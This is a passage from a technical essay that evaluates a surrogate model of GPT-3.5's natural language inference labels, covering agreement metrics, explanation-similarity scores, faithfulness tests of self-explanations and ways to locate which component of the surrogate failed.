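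Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for how often each labeler uses each label but not for how often each labeler is right. A 90%-accurate classifier whose mistakes were independent of GPT-3.5's would still agree with it on about 73–75% of pairs, for a kappa of about 0.6, far above the small network's 0.339. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, makes the general point that overlap between two observers' responses mostly reflects their accuracy.

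*Error consistency*, a measure used in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare image classifiers with people, removes this effect. It applies the kappa formula to whether each labeler is right or wrong, instead of to the labels themselves. If the two have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the overlap expected by chance is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

The independent classifier would have an error consistency of 0. The gold labels would also score 0, despite their kappa of 0.709. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the score is always 0 when exactly one of the two labelers is perfect. It also shows that error consistency can't be high when the two accuracies are very different, so a low score for a weak surrogate is hard to interpret.

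With three labels, error consistency can also count two different answers as a match. For example, if the gold label is "neutral", it counts "entailment" from GPT-3.5 and "contradiction" from the surrogate as a match because both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that counts such pairs as disagreements and still adjusts for accuracy. Braun and Kunz's table doesn't contain enough data to calculate either measure for the surrogates, because it compares them only with GPT-3.5 and not with the gold labels.

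### Where GPT-3.5 departs from the gold labels

GPT-3.5 departs from the gold labels on 19.3% of pairs, and a surrogate cannot match it on those pairs by predicting the gold label. By rough calculation from the table, about 85% of these departures were on pairs with a neutral gold label. GPT-3.5 labeled only about half of the neutral pairs correctly and called most of the rest entailments. Neutral pairs labeled as entailments made up roughly 60–70% of all its departures.

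A good surrogate of GPT-3.5 should reproduce this tendency on the same pairs. One could test this by splitting the pairs with a neutral gold label into those GPT-3.5 labeled "entailment" and those it labeled "neutral". A surrogate that captured the reason for GPT-3.5's departures from the gold label would answer "entailment" more often in the first group, while one that merely favors "entailment" would give that answer equally often in both.

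But some of these departures may not be mistakes. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had labeled "incorrectly" and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise was that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis was that the speaker thought they would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The gold label was neutral, but the model answered "entailment", as did 66 of the 100 people who later labeled the pair. In a set of about 1,500 SNLI pairs with 100 new labels each, the new majority label differed from the original for 25% of pairs, although the pairs in this set seem harder than average.

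Ambiguity complicates the proposed check, since any competent classifier will tend to predict "entailment" for pairs that most people consider entailments. It would be fairer to compare pairs on which human votes split in similar ways. The target model may also be least consistent on ambiguous pairs, and a surrogate shouldn't have to explain departures that disappear when researchers repeat the prompt. They should therefore repeat the prompt several times for these pairs in particular, and keep only the departures that recur.

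### Other sentences and newer models

All these results come from the 30.8% of the data that passed Braun and Kunz's filter for simple sentences. If the small network agreed with GPT-3.5 on 56.6% of those pairs, its agreement across all of SNLI could be anywhere from 17%, if it disagreed on every discarded pair, to 87%, if it agreed on all of them. A more useful report would give label agreement both for the pairs the surrogate can process and for the whole dataset, with a stated default label for pairs it can't process. The default should be the target model's most common label, and the results should include a baseline that gives every pair that label.

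As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the study on a newer model. A repeat could easily add the missing measurements, but a highly accurate target would be harder to test in one respect. If the target matched the gold labels on 95% of pairs, it would depart from them on only one pair in twenty, and many of those pairs would probably be ambiguous. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a surrogate could match the target's departures because it shares the general tendencies of strong models. Scoring a second language model's labels against the target's in the same way would show how much agreement on departures to expect without any explanation specific to the target.

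## Comparing the surrogate's explanations with the model's own

Two models can give a sentence pair the same label for different reasons, so Braun and Kunz compared explanations as well as labels. They turned the surrogates' phrase relations into sentences and compared them with the reasons GPT-3.5 wrote for its own labels. The surrogates' explanations were usually false, while GPT-3.5's were usually true. But a true explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model chose its label, and Braun and Kunz did not test GPT-3.5's explanations for this.

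### Turning phrase relations into sentences

Braun and Kunz wrote five templates, and which one is used depends on the surrogate's label and on whether the two phrases fill the same slot, as two verbs do.

| Label | Phrases | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | same slot | *x* is not the same as *y* |
| contradiction | different slots | if the premise has *x* in its slot, the hypothesis cannot have *y* in the other |
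| entailment | same slot | *x* is the same as *y* |
| entailment | different slots | if the premise has *x* in its slot, the hypothesis must have *y* in the other |
| neutral | a hypothesis phrase that no premise phrase entails | there is no indication of *y* |

In one example, a young woman sits on the grass among dogs in the premise and on a couch with the dogs in the hypothesis. Both networks produced "Grass is not the same as couch." This is the right reason, and it identifies the two conflicting phrases.

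The small network's explanation was worse for the treadmill example. For "A man exercising", it consisted of three claims: that the two men are the same, that "get" is the same as "exercising", and that a man on a treadmill has to be exercising. The first is trivial, the second is false, and only the third resembles a reason a person would give. Entailment explanations tend to be long because the combining rules require support for every phrase of the hypothesis, whereas one conflict is enough for a contradiction.

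In a third example, two men are shopping for orange juice, and the hypothesis is that they are getting breakfast. Both networks gave a neutral explanation, but the small network's was that nothing indicates "getting", while the large network's was that nothing indicates "breakfast". If the templates list every unsupported phrase, each network treated the phrase that the other found unsupported as supported. Comparing only the labels would not have revealed this difference.

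The template's fixed wording also introduces errors. "Dogs" entails "animals", but the template turns this correct relation into the false statement that dogs are the same as animals. If a network wrongly predicted that "man" contradicts "uniform", the template would produce the true statement that a man is not the same as a uniform. Someone who judges only whether the statement is true would therefore reject the correct relation and accept the wrong one.

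The templates also need a definite value for each phrase relation, but the networks produce probabilities, and Braun and Kunz do not explain how they convert these into values. Choosing each relation's most probable value can leave no contradictory phrases to report even when the label is contradiction. For example, if each of the large network's 25 relations had a 4% chance of being a contradiction, the probability of at least one contradiction would be 1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.64, which is high enough to make the label contradiction.

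### The human ratings

Three raters with backgrounds related to machine learning judged a random sample of 100 explanations from the development set. They answered four questions about each of GPT-3.5's explanations:

- Which subjects, verbs, objects, locations and items of clothing does it mention?
- Does it describe a relationship between phrases?
- If it is true, is GPT-3.5's label correct?
- Is it true?

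The raters judged whether each of the surrogates' explanations was true given the full sentences, and whether it was true given only the extracted phrases. Braun and Kunz report one figure per network and do not specify which of these two judgments it is based on.

| Judgment | Share of explanations | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases that GPT-3.5's explanation mentions | – | 0.640 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation relates phrases | 84.2% | 0.316 |
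| GPT-3.5's explanation supports its label | 96.8% | 0.858 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation is true | 86.3% | 0.287 |
| Small network's explanation is true | 27.4% | 0.553 |
| Large network's explanation is true | 21.1% | 0.522 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, like Cohen's kappa, but works for more than two raters. It can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all the answers are the same. If 84.2% of the answers about relating phrases were "yes", two raters would agree by chance on 0.842² + 0.158², or 73%, of the explanations, and a kappa of 0.316 would mean they agreed on about 82%. The raters therefore probably agreed that most of the explanations relate phrases, but agreed much less on which ones do not.

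The five percentages correspond to 80, 92, 82, 26 and 20 explanations out of 95, so five of the 100 seem to be missing. The difference of six explanations between the two networks could easily be chance, but the gap between either network and GPT-3.5 is far too large for that.

The small network gave the same label as GPT-3.5 on about 56% of pairs, but only 27% of its explanations were true. Unless the sample was unusual, at least about half of its matching labels came with a false explanation. Some of these explanations may be false because of the template wording, and others because phrase relations lost their meaning during fitting.

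Braun and Kunz find the 84.2% encouraging because it suggests that a better surrogate of the same kind could reproduce most of GPT-3.5's explanations. But the figure is weak evidence of how GPT-3.5 decides. The raters could count any phrases, including ones outside the five slots, and they were not asked about the combining rules. GPT-3.5 may also have imitated the six sample reasons from the training data that it had just been shown. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a list of templates such as "X is the same as Y" covers 97.4% of the reasons in e-SNLI's training set. Asking the raters the same question about human-written reasons would have shown whether 84.2% is more than imitation would produce.

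Braun and Kunz also measured how much the phrases mentioned in the explanations overlap. They used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items that two sets share divided by the total number of different items in the two sets. The average was 0.423 for the small network and 0.384 for the large one.

Neither figure comes with a chance level, which could be fairly high. For example, "A man inspects a uniform" and "The man is sleeping" contain five phrases between them. If two explanations each mentioned two of these phrases at random, their average similarity would be 0.30.

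The measure also penalises sound explanations. Suppose GPT-3.5 had written that shopping for orange juice does not mean getting breakfast. That explanation mentions four phrases, a verb and an object from each sentence. The large network's explanation mentions only "breakfast", so the similarity would be 0.25, although both explanations identify the same gap. The opposite problem can arise with entailment, where the template covers every phrase and a language model may mention only one. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) found that model-written explanations are often selective, as human ones are.

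### Similarity of wording

Braun and Kunz then compared the texts automatically, using three scores:

- *Cosine similarity* turns each explanation into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.
- Jaccard similarity, applied here to words, is the share of all the different words that appear in both explanations.
- *BERTScore* pairs each word with the most similar word in the other explanation, using a language model's representation of the words in context.

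Each row below compares one set of explanations with GPT-3.5's.

| Explanations | Cosine | Jaccard | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.808 | 0.277 | 0.604 |
| Small network | 0.779 | 0.196 | 0.463 |
| Large network | 0.771 | 0.182 | 0.455 |

The networks' explanations have almost as high a cosine similarity to GPT-3.5's as the human explanations do. But zero is not a meaningful baseline for these scores, because any two short explanations of NLI labels share common words and a similar subject. To interpret the scores, we would need to know the similarity between mismatched explanations, such as GPT-3.5's reason for the woman on the grass and the network's reason for the orange juice. Braun and Kunz do not report this.

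The conclusion depends heavily on the missing score for mismatched explanations. The small network's score would be 93% of the way from that baseline to the human reasons' score if the baseline were 0.40, but only 24% of the way if it were 0.77. A fair baseline would mix up explanations only among pairs with the same label, since each label has its own template wording. It would also need separate scores for the templates and the human reasons, which differ in style.

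In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasons in a prompt's solved examples with reasons from other items. Accuracy on e-SNLI was 5 to 16 points lower than with matching reasons in examples chosen for their faithfulness scores. The models still kept much of their accuracy, which suggests that even a mismatched reason can carry information about the task. A similarity score could also reflect this general information.

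Word overlap has a different problem, which is that the templates lower it even when the reasoning matches. "Grass is not the same as couch" and "The woman cannot be on the grass and on the couch at the same time" give the same reason but share only 4 of their 14 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.29. "Grass is the same as couch" means the opposite of the first sentence, yet its similarity to that sentence is 0.86. The comparison also favors the human reasons, because GPT-3.5's prompt included six of them as examples of style.

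Comparing the content directly would be better. Researchers could extract the related phrases and the relation between them from each of GPT-3.5's explanations, then check these against the network's phrase relations. They should report the result separately for pairs where the labels match, because explanations for different labels can hardly agree.

### An explanation written after the label

Even a perfect comparison would only show how closely the surrogate matches GPT-3.5's self-explanations, which GPT-3.5 wrote after its labels. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses *y* ⊕ *ε* for this order, in which the explanation follows the label, and *ε* ⊕ *y* for the reverse, known as chain of thought.

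*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *causally* faithful if the label depends on it, which requires the model to write the explanation first. It is *explanatorily* faithful if it reflects how the model decided, whether the model wrote it before or after the label. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations after its labels, but they could still be explanatorily faithful. Although 96.8% of them support the label, this is little evidence of faithfulness, because a model that sees its own label can write a supporting reason even if it doesn't know or remember the real one.

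Asking for the explanation first would not necessarily help. Siegel and colleagues tried both orders on e-SNLI with Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. They measured faithfulness as a correlation, explained below, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model | Label first: accuracy | Label first: faithfulness | Explanation first: accuracy | Explanation first: faithfulness |
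|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7% | 0.245 | 47.6% | 0.141 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.1% | 0.227 | 55.5% | 0.189 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85.5% | 0.411 | 74.9% | 0.304 |

At every size, accuracy and faithfulness were both higher with the label first, so Braun and Kunz's choice of order was reasonable for this task. However, none of these scores is close to 1.

### Testing explanations with inserted words

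Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's label, so they create a known reason by editing the input. Atanasova and colleagues inserted words into a sentence until the label changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted words. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis changed the model's label from neutral to contradiction, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person," which doesn't mention "blue."

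They tested four versions of T5, a small language model, trained on the explanations in e-SNLI. They inserted words chosen at random and words chosen by a trained editor model, which together changed the predicted label on 61–67% of the items. In 49–58% of those cases, the model's explanation didn't mention the inserted words. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Atanasova and colleagues ran a second test, which is closer to phrase comparison. They extracted X and Y from explanations in forms such as "X is the same as Y" and gave them to the model as a new premise and hypothesis. If the explanation was faithful, the label should have stayed the same. They could build a new pair for only 39–45% of items, and the label changed on 8–10% of all items. For example, one model labeled a pair neutral, with the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat.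 It predicted "entailment" when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat".

The inserted-word test has a loophole. A model that copied the entire input as its explanation would never omit an inserted word, so it would get a perfect score while revealing nothing. Siegel and colleagues closed the loophole in 2024 with the *correlational counterfactual test*, which asks whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They measure a word's influence by how far it shifts the model's label probabilities:

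TVD = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word.

In one of their examples, the premise has horses pulling a carriage, and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny." Adding "joyous" before "horses" in the premise moved Llama 2 70B from 75% neutral to 94% contradiction, a shift of 0.70. The new explanation was that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny. This makes little sense as an inference, and a human rater would probably have marked it false, but the explanation passes because it identifies the word that changed the model's prediction.

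### Larger and newer models

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 75 models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models within a family gave more faithful explanations, and faithfulness rose with accuracy.

They also found that the correlation depends heavily on how often the insertions matter. Let T be the share of influential words that explanations mention, F the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and *k* the number of influential insertions divided by the number of uninfluential ones. If a word counts as influential only when it changes the label, the correlation is

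φ = √k (T − F) / √[(Tk + F)((1 − T)k + 1 − F)].

With T = 0.8 and F = 0.3, this gives 0.50 when half the insertions matter (*k* = 1) but only 0.11 when about one in a hundred does (*k* = 0.01). The explanations are equally informative in both cases, so Siegel and colleagues added a measure that does not depend on *k*. They ask for explanations of different lengths, plot T against F for each, and take the area under the resulting curve. The area is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones.

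Larger models' explanations still fail on individual items. In one item, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, was 99.8% confident in "neutral" and explained that he could be sweeping indoors. After Siegel and colleagues changed "building" to "greyish building", it was 93.8% confident in "entailment" and explained that sweeping implies being outdoors. The model used the sweeping to justify both labels, and its second explanation didn't mention "greyish", the word that changed its answer.

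The test covers only single adjectives and adverbs, does not recognise synonyms, and misses redundant reasons. For example, under Braun and Kunz's combining rules, once one pair of phrases is contradictory, a second contradiction cannot change the label, so the test would count the second as unimportant. A model that compares phrases would then score lower for faithfully mentioning both.

### Biased prompts

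*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes another test, which Turpin and colleagues published the same year. The researcher adds a bias to the prompt, for example by suggesting an answer or making "A" the right choice in every solved example. If the bias changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues applied this test to explanations that the model wrote before its answer. For NLI, the prompt could suggest "entailment" for a pair that the model normally calls neutral. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves* (2026) uses biased prompts on e-SNLI to study compressed versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

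Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the bias and so should not be expected to report it. For a surrogate, however, an unrecognised influence is still a reason for the label, so an explanation that omits it is incomplete. A more practical problem is that leading models have become harder to bias. Mayne and colleagues conclude that such tests do not scale to these models, since an explanation cannot be faulted for omitting an influence that had no effect.

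Mayne and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation helps a second model predict how the first will answer a related question. They report that a model's own explanations contain information that an outside observer lacks. This supports using current models' self-explanations as a standard of comparison, but the finding may not hold for GPT-3.5, which is much older.

### How far the tests can be trusted

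Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all tests of this kind measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model could produce its labels and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. Siegel and colleagues reply that the tests do reveal something about how the model decides, because if changing a word changes the label, the decision depends on that word. Both points seem right. A failed test shows that the explanation left out something that influenced the label, but passing doesn't show how the model used the word.

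The tests also produce conflicting results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several on 11 open models, and the results differed widely. Dhaini and colleagues applied two other tests to four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and the results conflicted for about half of the self-explanations.

Some of that disagreement may come from the threshold Dhaini and colleagues set for one test, where they counted only the top-scoring quarter of explanations as faithful. If half the explanations passed the other test, independently of their scores on the first, the two tests would disagree on 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 50%, of them. The result therefore gives little sign that the tests measure the same thing, but it doesn't show that they contradict each other.

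Asking a model which change to the input would alter its answer has not worked well either. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* reports that models usually propose much larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they usually propose one that does not alter the answer.

### What a match or a mismatch can show

The small network and GPT-3.5 might both explain that the man can't be sleeping because he is inspecting a uniform, even if GPT-3.5 based its label on the word "sleeping" alone. Their explanations could match because the surrogate's design and GPT-3.5's sample reasons both reflect how people explain these labels.

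A mismatch between the explanations is ambiguous too. The surrogate may be wrong about what determined GPT-3.5's answer, or GPT-3.5's explanation may be unfaithful, like Qwen's explanation about sweeping. Both explanations could also be correct, if several phrases affected the answer and each explanation cites a different one.

How much either outcome should count depends on how often the self-explanations are faithful. Suppose that a faithful self-explanation matches the surrogate's explanation 90% of the time if the surrogate is right about the decision, and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Suppose also that an unfaithful self-explanation matches 60% of the time in either case, simply because both are plausible. If *f* is the share of self-explanations that are faithful, a match multiplies the odds that the surrogate is right by

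(0.9*f* + 0.6(1 − *f*)) / (0.1*f* + 0.6(1 − *f*)).

The table gives this factor and the corresponding one for a mismatch, using the same invented numbers.

| Share of faithful self-explanations | A match multiplies the odds by | A mismatch divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If many explanations matched, these factors could not simply be multiplied together, because the same habit of giving plausible reasons could produce every match. Braun and Kunz conclude from the low similarity that their explanatory hypothesis is probably not very faithful to GPT-3.5. The label results support that conclusion better than the explanations do, because the hypothesis is meant to explain GPT-3.5's labels, and GPT-3.5's explanations are only its own account of them.

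Researchers could make the comparison more informative by first running the inserted-word test and keeping only the items on which the self-explanation mentions the word that changed the label. To avoid treating either explanation as the standard, they could also follow Mayne and colleagues' design and give a second model the surrogate's explanation for some pairs and the self-explanation for others. They could then measure which explanations better help the second model predict the target model's labels on related pairs. If the surrogate's explanations helped more, the surrogate would be useful even where the two explanations disagree.

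## Finding out whether the hypothesis or the implementation failed

Braun and Kunz's networks agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about half of the pairs. GPT-3.5 may not compare phrases and combine the results, in which case no network built on the hypothesis that it does could imitate it well. Or the hypothesis may be right, but the parser, word vectors and training were too weak for the networks to match GPT-3.5. Braun and Kunz suspect a combination of the two.

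The implementation was certainly weak. GPT-3.5 matched the gold labels on 80.7% of the pairs. The small network agreed with GPT-3.5 too rarely to have matched the gold labels on more than about three-quarters of the pairs, even though Braun and Kunz kept only simple sentences. Other models with similar combining rules reach about 90% accuracy on all of SNLI.

The explanatory hypothesis could also be wrong. To test it, researchers need a surrogate whose parts work. They could build one by replacing the fitted networks with the target model's own judgments of the parts.

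### Asking the model about each part

Srikanth and Rudinger ran an experiment of this kind in 2025, although their aim was to measure how logically consistent language models are. They used 1,000 random pairs from SNLI's test set and six models.

1. Llama-3-8B split each hypothesis into atoms, imitating hand-written examples. The examples follow a linguistic theory that treats a sentence as a list of claims about an event. "The juggler performs at a party" claims, among other things, that there is a juggler, that the juggler performs and that the performance is at a party.
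2. Each tested model labeled the whole premise–hypothesis pair, after seeing 12 solved examples.
3. The same model judged whether the hypothesis entails each atom. Srikanth and Rudinger kept only the atoms it accepted.
4. The same model labeled each remaining atom against the premise.

In the earlier example of the father and daughter who ride a lawn mower down a street, the hypothesis "two men cut grass by hand" splits into six atoms.

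| Atom | Label |
|---|---|
| There are two people. | entailment |
| There are two people who are men. | contradiction |
| There are people cutting. | entailment |
| There are people cutting grass. | entailment |
| There is a method of cutting grass. | entailment |
| The method of cutting grass is by hand. | contradiction |

One contradictory atom is enough to make the pair a contradiction, and this pair has two. The fourth label is debatable, since people can drive a mower down a street without cutting anything. Calling that atom neutral would not change the result for this pair, but for the hypothesis "Two people cut grass" it would change the result from entailment to neutral.

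A model's answers are consistent if applying the combining rules to its atom labels gives the label it gave the whole pair. The consistency rate is therefore the label agreement of a rule-based surrogate that uses the model's own judgments of the parts. This surrogate has no word vectors and needs no fitting.

| Model | Label agreement (consistency) | Accuracy, whole pair | Accuracy, combined atom labels | Agreement where the model was right | Agreement where the model was wrong |
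|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.2% | 87.7% | 84.8% | 89.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 89.8% | 81.3% | 86.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.2% | 85.2% | 82.9% | 88.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.9% | 84.2% | 78.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.4% | 82.1% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 46.9% |

Even the lowest figure, 74.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo, is far above the small network's agreement of about 56% with an earlier GPT-3.5. Taken at face value, the gap suggests that poor judgments of the parts caused much of the small network's disagreement.

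But a model's accuracy is also how often the gold labels match its answers, and for all six models this is higher than the consistency rate. Human labels predict GPT-3.5-turbo's answers better (82.1%) than combining its own answers about the atoms does (74.4%). For GPT-4o, the two methods are almost equally good.

The atom labels predict the models' mistakes better than the gold labels, which by definition never predict them. GPT-4o mislabeled 115 pairs, and its combined atom labels gave the same wrong answer on 86 of them. If the atom labels were unrelated to these mistakes, about 10 would match. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the combined labels matched 84 of 179 mistakes, compared with about 22 expected.

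Some of these matches probably come from ambiguous pairs, where many competent readers would disagree with the gold label in the same way. Researchers could check this by applying the rules to a different model's atom labels. If Llama-3-70B's atom labels predicted GPT-4o's mistakes as accurately as GPT-4o's own did, the matches would reveal little about how GPT-4o in particular decides.

Agreement also varied by label. GPT-3.5-turbo's atom labels fit its label for the whole pair in 90.9% of cases when that label was neutral, 70.4% when it was entailment, and 64.2% when it was contradiction. In more than a third of the pairs it called contradictions, it labeled no atom contradictory. This is evidence against the combining rules, unless the atoms left out the information that made the pair contradictory.

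### Faults in the atom test

The atoms sometimes lose information. For example, "The man is sleeping" might become "There is a man" and "There is a person sleeping." The premise "A man inspects a uniform" contradicts neither atom, because somebody else could be asleep. Srikanth and Rudinger found that such changes in who or what a phrase refers to caused some of GPT-4o's inconsistencies. Other atoms had wording rare in SNLI, such as "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich." Crowd workers also wrote each hypothesis to fit a particular label, so a single atom often expresses that label more weakly than the full sentence.

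Discarding the atoms that a model rejects can also create an inconsistency. In one pair, a man rides a bicycle down a paved trail, and the hypothesis is that he is riding on the sidewalk. GPT-4o correctly labeled the pair neutral but wrongly judged that the hypothesis does not entail "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk," so that atom was dropped. The premise entailed all the remaining atoms, so the rules gave entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger found this kind of error in 6 of 50 inconsistent pairs that GPT-4o had labeled neutral or contradictory. Missing atoms seem to be a smaller problem, since the atoms covered the whole hypothesis in 49 of 50 randomly chosen pairs.

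The consistency rates therefore also depend on an implementation, and better atoms might raise them. The comparison with Braun and Kunz is also loose because they studied text-davinci-003, not GPT-3.5-turbo, and kept only simple sentences, whereas Srikanth and Rudinger sampled the test set at random. Most importantly, Srikanth and Rudinger's models compared each atom with the whole premise, so the experiment does not test the claim that GPT-3.5 compares pairs of phrases. At most, it supports the claim that the model combines partial judgments by rules.

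Even that support is weak, because a model can answer questions about a pair's atoms consistently without using those answers to label the pair. Someone who has memorized that 12 × 12 is 144 may also know that 12 × 10 is 120 and 12 × 2 is 24, without having added 120 and 24 to get 144. Correct answers about a pair and its atoms are logically connected, so a model that always answered correctly would be perfectly consistent however it worked. Low consistency is more informative if researchers have ruled out faulty atoms.

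### Models built to reason over parts

Some NLI models are interpretable by design because they can reach a label only by applying rules to judgments about parts of the input. Their performance shows how well such rules can solve the task, which helps in judging whether Braun and Kunz's implementation was weak. It is not evidence that a general-purpose language model uses these rules.

Stacey and colleagues' 2022 model, which divides the hypothesis after each noun phrase, labels 90.33% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 90.77% for BERT, the ordinary classifier it is based on. The model was trained without labels for the pieces, using only constraints such as the rule that a contradictory pair must have at least one contradictory piece. When Stacey and colleagues checked its decisions about individual pieces against the words highlighted in e-SNLI, 84.75% were correct. Strict combining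 rules are therefore compatible with high accuracy, so they cannot be the main reason the small network did so poorly.

However, this model compares each piece with the entire premise. It also evaluates longer pieces made by joining neighboring ones, and it tended to rely on them. Hiding the longer pieces in a tenth of the training examples raised accuracy on pieces to 87.91% but did not improve accuracy on whole pairs. Stacey and colleagues warn that each decision about a piece is as opaque as any neural network's and may still depend on cue words.

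Wu and colleagues' classifier is closer to Braun and Kunz's explanatory hypothesis because it compares phrases with phrases. The best version that represented each phrase using only its own words reached 79.4% on SNLI. This suggests that high accuracy is harder to reach by comparing isolated phrases, even with better phrase representations than Braun and Kunz had. But 79.4% is close to GPT-3.5's accuracy on the filtered pairs, so low accuracy alone does not rule out phrase comparison as an account of GPT-3.5.

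*MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu et al., 2025) takes an approach closer to natural logic. A language model edits the premise in small steps until it becomes the hypothesis, and an NLI model labels each step. The final label is the first one that is not entailment, or entailment if there is none. GPT-4o's accuracy on MultiNLI was 73.55% when it labeled the steps and 83.58% when it labeled whole pairs, so the two methods must have given different labels on at least 10% of the pairs. On SICK, a dataset of simpler sentences built to test logical structure, labeling steps instead of whole pairs raised accuracy slightly, from 60.38% to 61.05%.

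Negru and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had seen MultiNLI during training. If so, it may have partly remembered the labels for whole pairs, which would not help it label newly written intermediate steps. A surrogate that uses rules to combine partial judgments would then disagree with GPT-4o on familiar pairs, even if GPT-4o combined such judgments on unfamiliar ones. Researchers should include newly written pairs when diagnosing a failed surrogate.

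### Locating the faulty component

When a surrogate has several components, researchers can inspect what each one produces. Negru and colleagues asked four people to score MorphNLI's explanations on 20 pairs from each dataset, and to judge separately whether the edits alone were good enough to infer the right label. The edits scored 95.6% on SICK and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but the full explanations, which also included the NLI model's label for each step, scored only about 70% on both. The NLI model was evidently losing information that the edits had preserved. In a separate sample of 20 errors per dataset, they traced 45% of the SICK errors to the NLI model and 45% to faulty edits. For MultiNLI, the figures were 50% and 20%. Most of the remaining errors came from a step that rewrites passive sentences as active ones.

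Braun and Kunz's raters judged each surrogate explanation against both the full sentences and the extracted phrases, so their data would allow a similar check. If an explanation is true of the phrases but false of the sentences, that suggests a fault in the extraction step. If it is false of both, that suggests a fault in the fitted networks or the templates. Reporting the two judgments separately would show which problem was more common.

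Inspection finds errors, but it doesn't show how much fixing them would improve label agreement. Measuring that requires replacing one component and leaving the rest unchanged. *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) provides a good example. Braun and Kunz had pointed to its system as a better-built model with similar rules. The system uses a language model to split the premise, rather than the hypothesis, into short facts. If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the label is contradiction. Otherwise, the label is entailment if any single fact entails the hypothesis, and neutral if none does. The table shows accuracy on Adversarial NLI, a deliberately difficult dataset.

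| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, whole premise | 58.5% |
| Same classifier applied to each fact, with fixed rules | 54.9% |
| With an extra fact written for the particular hypothesis | 57.4% |
| With the extra fact and training on the facts | 60.7% |

With the same rules but better facts and training, the system beat the ordinary classifier, so the first attempt was not good evidence that reasoning over parts reduces accuracy. However, the language model that wrote the extra fact was given the hypothesis and put the relevant information into one sentence, so part of the reasoning may have moved into the fact-writing step, where nobody can inspect it.

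For Braun and Kunz's surrogate, the following order would test the simplest explanations first. Researchers should measure the surrogate's agreement with the target model, not its accuracy. Because text-davinci-003 is retired, they would first have to build the same surrogate for a current model.

1. *Refit the networks to the target model's labels.* This rules out the possibility that they learned to imitate the human annotators instead.
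2. *Replace the networks with the target model's own phrase labels.* The slots and rules stay the same. For "A man inspects a uniform" and "The man is sleeping", this takes only six questions, one for each pairing of a premise phrase with a hypothesis phrase. A large rise in agreement would mean that the word vectors or the fitting were at fault.
3. *Replace the five slots with phrases that cover the whole sentence.* When Wu and colleagues swapped their phrases for units organized around verbs, which resemble Braun and Kunz's slots, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%.
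4. *Change the combining rules.* Huang kept one model's atom judgments and replaced strict rules with summed probabilities. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.6% for hypotheses with two atoms and from 77.9% to 82.6% for those with three.
5. *Let each comparison use more of the sentence pair.* In *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), where the premises are images, judging atoms independently did worse than the other methods on hypotheses with two or more atoms.

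The first three changes leave the explanatory hypothesis intact, so if agreement remains low after all three, the hypothesis is probably wrong. The last two changes alter the hypothesis. For example, if summing probabilities raises agreement, that supports a different hypothesis, that the model weighs its partial judgments instead of applying strict rules to them.

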